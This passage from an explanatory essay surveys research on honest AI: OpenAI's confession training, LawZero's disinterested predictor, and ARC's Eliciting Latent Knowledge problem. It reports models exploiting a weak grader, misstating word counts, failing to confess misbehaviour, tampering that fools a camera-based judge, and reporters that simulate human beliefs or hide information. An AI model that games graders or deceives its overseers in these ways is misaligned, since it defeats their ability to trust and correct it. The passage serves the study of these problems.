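OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to reward honesty separately. After answering, the model is told to write a report that lists what the answer should have done, assesses whether it did so, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the report for honesty alone, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line, except that a model can report itself and still keep the reward for what it did.

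In one test, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence but did not get the counts right. A grader that didn't count the words could wrongly accept the letter. In its confession, the model wrote that it had not met the requirement.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to confess and ran it on tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4% of cases. As worded, that figure counts all cases, including those in which the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour it left unreported would be higher. If it had misbehaved in a fifth of cases, for example, it would have failed to report 22% of its misbehaviour. OpenAI says most of the missed confessions came from real confusion, such as over an ambiguous instruction.

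In a second, more surprising experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak grader for both the answers and the confessions. The model learned to exploit it, and its answers came to be rated more accurate by the weak grader but less accurate by a stronger one. Yet its confessions became more honest during training, and by the end it admitted nearly every failure to comply. OpenAI suggests that it is generally easier to give a truthful account backed by evidence than to invent a consistent one that gets past the grader. It calls the work a proof of concept, with relatively little training.

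Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it. The strong model would still give the 60 false answers, though it might then report that it believed something else, and the company could send those questions to experts. If the company began deducting points from answers because of the confessions, the model would again have an incentive to hide things. The grader may also mark an honest report that the websites are wrong as a mistake if it relies on those websites.

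### A predictor with nothing to gain

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, a paper from the AI safety research organisation LawZero, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues propose to stop rewarding persuasive answers. They argue that RLHF explicitly rewards outputs for their effects on evaluators' preferences, and so favours systems that steer people instead of simply answering them.

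Their system would estimate the probability that a statement is true, given the evidence. Training would aim only to remove inconsistencies among these estimates. The system's answers to users would never feed back into training, and developers would not select later versions based on the results of those answers, so no answer could become more likely because somebody liked it. Bengio and colleagues call such a predictor disinterested. It could still forecast how people will lie, or what effect its own answers will have, but training would not favor answers for their effects. Where a task needs action, separate code that people can inspect would do the planning, and the predictor would check it.

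With this system, there would be no rater for a polished site or an irrelevant link to impress, so two of the three gaps would no longer affect training. Errors on reliable sites are harder to deal with. If most of the available evidence comes from those sites, even an ideal predictor may repeat their errors, although these would be honest mistakes. The predictor must also learn to distinguish whether a statement is true from whether credible people would write it.

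Bengio and colleagues give two semi-formal arguments, one for the predictor's accuracy and one for its safety. Both assume that the predictor's answers are close to the probabilities ideal Bayesian reasoning would give. The design also has a commercial disadvantage, because the company could not use its customers' ratings even to choose between two versions of the predictor.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the judge

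*Eliciting latent knowledge*, which Christiano, Cotra and Xu wrote for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a problem with any reward based on a judge's verdict. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of machinery. Part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and people approve the sequences that seem to end well. But a sequence can look good because it interferes with the camera. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* (2022) gives the example of a thief taping a photograph of the diamond over the lens.

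To forecast that picture correctly, the predictor must in some sense represent the tampering. ARC proposes training a second output, the reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?", using answers that people supply. This training could produce either a "direct translator", which puts what the predictor represents into words, or a "human simulator", which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

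| Training question | Reward for the direct translator | Reward for the human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The judge is right | 1 | 1 |
| The judge is fooled | 0 | 1 |

If the judge is fooled on a share e of the questions, the direct translator earns an average reward of 1 − e and the human simulator earns 1. Any such mistakes make the reward favour the simulator, which is an outer failure. If the judge is never fooled, the two earn the same reward, and the learning algorithm's tendencies determine which one the developers get. They could still get the simulator, but that would be an inner failure. The websites example has the same structure, with the sites in place of the human judge.

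Source checks and debate make e smaller, but they don't change which reporter does better on the remaining questions. Christiano and colleagues consider a judge who knows much more. Suppose people could think of 100 weaknesses in the camera's software, and a vault operator exploits the ninth and labels the result herself. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer will get this example wrong, but one that imitates a person who checks all 100 weaknesses will get it right. That second reporter will still fail to report tampering that depends on physics no human understands.

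ARC then assumes that debate and similar methods work perfectly, so that AI assistants can teach people new science. Even this may not be enough, because explaining everything the predictor has learned could take far more computing power than training it did. A model might learn to predict how proteins fold long before anyone has the computing power to train one that explains why. ARC wants a solution that adds only a little to the cost of training, since developers might otherwise skip it.

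### Ways out of the argument

The argument applies unless training uses something other than the judge's verdict. Lie detectors use the model's internal activity, and Lang and Forré's method uses a model of the judge's mistakes. Confessions still depend on a grader, but OpenAI hopes that telling the grader the truth will be the easiest option. Bengio and colleagues' method avoids the judge, but they still have to ensure that the predictor's answers match what it has inferred about the world.

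ARC considered several penalties that might favour the translator, including one on complexity. A translator only has to look up where the diamond is, whereas a simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor represents the world as individual atoms, translating "the diamond is in the room" could be more complicated than imitating a person.

Another ARC proposal would penalise a reporter that gives plausible answers whatever predictor it is attached to. Astral Codex Ten compares this to testing a fake interpreter. Someone who claims to translate Chinese, but "translates" Japanese and Klingon just as fluently, is probably making it up. A bad reporter could pass this test by memorising what its own predictor looks like and giving nonsense answers for any other. Christiano and colleagues were more hopeful about limiting computing time. They could not rule out a set of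 training questions for which honest translation would be the method that needed the least computing time.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) then offered prizes for new ideas. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards. One popular idea was to reward the reporter if its answers help a second AI system with some task, since true answers should be more useful than a simulation of human beliefs. But a reporter could hide useful information in answers that nobody can check, such as answers about events on the dark side of the moon. ARC gave prizes to the better versions of this idea because defeating them required a further pessimistic assumption. It did not consider any of the main types of proposal a solution.

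These objections reflect a very high standard, under which ARC rejects a method as soon as anyone can describe a possible system on which it would fail, however unlikely. Its researchers chose this standard because they fear that methods that work on today's systems could break down quickly as AI becomes more capable than people. They still expect some of the rejected methods, including some of the simplest, to play a part in practice.

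The argument also applies only if the system can predict the judge's mistakes. Even then, the experiments suggest that training doesn't always find the policy with the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave's models became honest under some conditions even though undetected lies would have earned more reward. OpenAI's model confessed to a grader it might have fooled. In both cases, the researchers could check whether the model was telling the truth, using the background text or a stronger grader. The company has no such check on the 60 questions until someone discovers that the websites are wrong.
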